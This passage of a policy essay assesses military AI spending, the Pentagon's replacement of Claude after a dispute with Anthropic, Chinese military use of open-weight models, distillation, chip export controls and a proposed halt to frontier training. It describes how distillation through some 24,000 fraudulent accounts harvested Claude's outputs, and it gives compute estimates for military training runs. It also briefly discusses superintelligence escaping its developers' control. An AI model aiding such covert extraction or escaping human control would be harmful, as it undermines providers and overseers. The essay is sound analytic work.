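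The 2027 request is far larger. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of that is in the base budget. The rest is in a separate request for mandatory funds, which fall outside the annual spending bills, so the total shouldn't be counted as money already spent.

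The same request includes $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres that the government would mostly own. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) says this would pay for a central site for training models, regional computing centres near military headquarters and portable centres for the field. The leading projects in the department's AI strategy would get an extra $500 million, about 1% as much.

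| Spending | Amount | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | Drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
| Autonomy software, part of the line above | $1.2 billion | Software shared between vehicles |
| Four contracts with AI companies, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion in total | Access to frontier models and work on military uses |
| Drones and defences against them, 2027 mandatory request | $53.6 billion | Vehicles, interceptors, logistics and training |
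| Government-owned AI infrastructure, 2027 mandatory request | $46.0 billion | Chips and data centres |
| Four technology companies' capital spending, 2026 plans | About $725 billion | Mostly data centres and their equipment |

The four contracts, worth up to $200 million each, went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, even at their maximum, they equal about 0.1% of the technology companies' planned capital spending. Civilian customers and investors pay for general models, and the department buys access for a small fraction of the development cost.

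The ratio doesn't show which spending produces military capability. Much of the $725 billion supports search, advertising and ordinary cloud storage, and none of it connects Claude to a classified network. More importantly, a ministry has to judge what its next billion dollars would achieve. Another $1 billion would raise the companies' budgets by 0.14%. Even if all the spending went on training compute, the scaling exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found implies that this increase would lower a model's loss by about 0.007%. The same billion would buy ten million drone guidance modules at $100 each.

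That comparison makes targeted investment look better than it is, because money doesn't turn into working weapons so easily, as the Replicator programme's shortfall showed. A ministry may also gain a lot from civilian spending that it could never have influenced. So the low cost of adaptation is a good reason for a ministry to spend its own money on it, but it is weak evidence of where most of the capability comes from.

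Government-owned data centres are harder to classify. They would count as integration if the department used them to run commercial models on secret networks, and as general scaling if it used them to pretrain its own general model. $46 billion would buy many chips, but the department would still need researchers who know how to train a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies.

### Losing Claude

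Removing a supplier can show how much an armed force depends on it. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model running on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, which cites Axios. The Department of Defense wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer*.

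Neither side gave way. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. In March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

The replacement took longer than planned. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). An internal memo allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", but prioritised removing Claude from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. On 5 October, 220 days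 after Hegseth's order and 39 days past the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Accounts of the transition conflict. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in the last week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Perhaps Maven's main functions had moved while some users kept Claude as an option. Michael had an obvious interest in describing a smooth transition, and most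 of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

The department replaced its only classified model in just over seven months, during a war. This is strong evidence against lasting dependence on any one company's model. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. No published measurements support this, and he was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. Still, several leading models could plausibly summarise reports and sort detections well.

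The case provides much weaker evidence about whether armed forces need frontier models, because the department replaced one frontier model with others. Running Maven for a month with last year's open-weight model would have taught it more. The change of supplier still created a useful experiment, because Maven's data, detectors and users presumably stayed much the same while the language model changed. The department could therefore compare the number of targets processed and errors found before and after the change, but it has not published such a comparison.

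The delay is stronger evidence about integration. Lauren Kahn, the CSET analyst, told the BBC that it showed such models "are not just plug and play". One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed the difference to how the models were connected to other systems. GenAI.mil had no way for other software to call its models, couldn't build agents and had no access to the official's inbox. A better model behind the same web page would not fix any of these problems.

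Models may have been harder to replace for hacking than for other work. A BBC source said department employees kept using Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May, Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When one model is clearly ahead at a task, losing access to it is a setback until a competitor catches up. Within weeks, though, AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as good at expert-level cyber tasks.

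The dispute also showed that a company that runs its own model can change or restrict it after a ministry has come to rely on it, a risk that better replacements would not remove. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that the department "reasonably feared" such interference (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). A court in California had ruled against the government in a parallel case in August. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse thought it likely to succeed (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

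The department had limited leverage over Anthropic. A contract worth up to $200 million is small for a company that investors valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. Anthropic also says that federal civilian agencies' use of Claude grew about twentyfold in a year, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. An armed force that pays so little of the cost of general models can't count on dictating the terms of their use.

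### What Chinese military researchers built with open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama with 13 billion parameters to build a military tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it to answer questions and hold conversations about military matters.

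The researchers said ChatBIT did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They didn't explain how they measured this, and Reuters could not establish whether the army had put the tool into service. They used only about 100,000 military dialogues, a sixteenth as many examples as EdgeRunner used for its military model. ChatBIT is good evidence that a military laboratory can adapt a foreign civilian model without permission, but not that the adapted model was useful to a commander.

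Reuters also described a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for aircraft. This work is closer to combat, but a paper on strategy is still far from a jammer that works against a real radar.

Later projects used Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the state-owned company Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model, and that the army was requesting DeepSeek in tenders too. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Speed was also easy to achieve in the US Air Force's planning experiments, and we can't tell from the researchers' claim how many of the assessments were right.

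By then, refusing to publish American models would have made little difference to such projects, because Chinese companies were publishing strong models of their own. How much an army loses by relying on these depends on how far they trail the frontier. AISI has put leading Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, a model that is *L* months behind can handle tasks of this relative length:

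follower's task length / leader's task length = 2^(−L/d)

If *d* is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a follower that lags by 4 to 7 months can handle tasks 36% to 55% as long as the leader can. Those months are valuable in cyber defence because an organisation with the better model can find and repair flaws before an enemy has the same tool. In staff work, few officers would notice that their summaries came from a model half a year old.

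The lag also varies by task and may grow after a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's. It might not stay the same if the frontier companies stopped training new models, since the followers get some of their progress from the leaders.

### Distillation

One way they get it is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher thousands of problems, saves its worked answers, discards those that a program finds wrong, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters or training data, so an ordinary paid account can be enough.

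In 2025, DeepSeek found that training a smaller model to copy a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than making it discover that reasoning through practice. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its R1 reasoning model or an earlier version of it. One of the fine-tuned models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

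The result fits the starting-rate mechanism, since worked examples show a model successes it would rarely produce by itself. It also means an army can benefit from a frontier training run it neither paid for nor had permission to use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three and favours export controls. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. The companies also do a lot of original research.

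Distillation has limits for military work. A Chinese laboratory would be unwise to send secret operational data to an American company, so it could collect general skills in coding or planning but would have to supply the military knowledge itself. A teacher model that refuses to write exploits can't provide examples of them. Companies can also find and close suspicious accounts, though judging by the 16 million exchanges, this can take a while. None of these defences works when the teacher is an open-weight model.

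### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Controls like these limit how much computing a country can do, so their effect on a military task depends on how much computing it needs.

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. ChatBIT had 13 billion parameters. If we assume that its 100,000 dialogues averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them took about 4 × 10^18 operations. A single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, could do that in about nine hours at 40% of its top speed. A frontier-scale training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 of the newer H100 chips about a month. An army can do the smaller run on chips it already has or can smuggle in, but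 a frontier-scale run requires computing infrastructure on an industrial scale.

In cyber operations, controls would mostly slow the development of stronger models. They would do less to stop attacks with existing ones, since each successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range cost only $168. A spy agency could afford thousands of runs at similar prices, so China's best hackers might have enough computing power even if the country as a whole were short of chips.

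Controls would have a smaller effect on staff work. Serving a large model to a million officers takes many chips, but a laptop can run a 20-billion-parameter model well enough to search manuals and write summaries. China's army would have to accept slower or weaker tools, but it could give the best ones to the headquarters that needed them most.

The detectors used for targeting need much less computing than either. In its October 2025 report, Reuters described a patent application from the Chinese army's Rocket Force University of Engineering for software that finds targets in satellite and aerial images. The applicants said they had used A100 chips for training, nearly three years after the United States restricted their sale to China. They may have bought the chips before the ban. A drone's onboard computer is even less like the products the controls cover, and labelled footage would probably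 be a greater constraint there than chips.

Weapons research could suffer most in the long run if general models speed up science as much as OpenAI's authors expect. A country with a tenth of the computing power could run far fewer automated researchers. This effect is the least certain, because it depends on models that don't exist yet.

Defenders of the controls are usually thinking of these future models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips, and that controls could decide whether China had them. He said that if China didn't get the chips, the United States and its allies could take a commanding lead, including in military technology. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which gives the policy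 some support.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He also said China's army would not rely on American chips, because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. Huang wants to sell chips to China, and Amodei would like his Chinese competitors to have fewer of them. Huang's second point is plausible for a finished weapon, but the Rocket Force patent suggests that military researchers will use American chips when they can get them.

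His first point is stronger, because controls can speed up the growth of the industry they are meant to hold back. But if China's chip industry took ten years to catch up, China's developers would still be short of computing power in the meantime. For military AI, that delay matters mainly where progress depends on frontier models, and it would hardly hinder an enemy's drone makers.

### A halt to frontier training

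Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a much broader restriction in November 2025. Their draft international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 operations or post-training an existing one with more than 10^23. It would also restrict research into better training methods and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

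The limit would stop new frontier models but allow models somewhat larger than Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. ChatBIT's fine-tuning would have used less than a ten-thousandth of the post-training allowance. A small detector trained for 600 passes over 100,000 images, at 20 billion operations per image, would need about a millionth of the limit for new models.

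| Military task | What a halt would stop or slow | What could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber operations | New base models and the largest practice runs | Attacks with existing models, better harnesses, smaller practice runs |
| Finding and striking targets | Better language models for sorting detections | Labelling images, retraining detectors, improving workflow software |
| Staff work and planning | Most further gains in general reasoning | Connecting existing models to classified data and teaching officers to use them |
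| Drones and aircraft | General models that control machines | Small detectors, navigation, flight tests and mass production |
| Weapons research | The very large speed-ups that need stronger AI | Conventional research with existing coding tools |

Cyber operations depend on general models more than any other task does, but existing models are already very capable. A halt would prevent the next jump in capability, but everyone who had the existing models would keep them. Chinese open-weight developers, who were only months behind, could use smaller training runs and distillation to get closer to the existing frontier, as far as the limits allowed, so the leader's advantage would probably shrink.

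In planning, the best general models met only 62% of the experts' requirements on MA-Bench. A ministry could pay planners to write thousands of exercises and train existing models on them without exceeding the limit. If progress then stalled because the models never succeeded at the harder exercises, that would be strong evidence for the dependence view.

Withholding frontier models would have little effect on drone programmes for years. It would prevent some possible improvements, such as using a stronger general model to label footage or write flight software, but Ukraine's developers would keep their data, test ranges and factories.

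MIRI's researchers wouldn't regard this as a failure, because their goal is to prevent superintelligence, which they think would probably kill everyone, rather than to end military AI. An agreement that lets armies keep their detectors and existing chatbots may also be easier to sign, because a general who believes that drones and artillery will decide the next war would give up very little.

The strongest military objection to a halt is that a rival might cheat, which matters most if superintelligence would bring military dominance. If Aschenbrenner is right, a country that secretly trained for two more years might gain the equivalent of decades of weapons research. The proposal's supporters can reply that inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of finding a secret run at that scale, because it needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They also think the cheating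 country would lose control of what it built and so gain no advantage.

Better training methods could also undermine a fixed limit on training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would match a run of 10^26 from about four and a half years earlier. MIRI's researchers included the restrictions on research for this reason. But such restrictions are much harder to check than a ban on data centres, and a military laboratory could describe almost any work on efficiency as an effort to fit a model onto a drone.

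Military secrecy would make inspection hardest at the largest sites. A government data centre like the central training site in the department's $46 billion request could hold enough chips for a frontier run, so an agreement would have to cover it, but it would also contain secrets that no government wants foreign inspectors to see. An agreement could safely exempt a workshop that trains detectors on eight chips.
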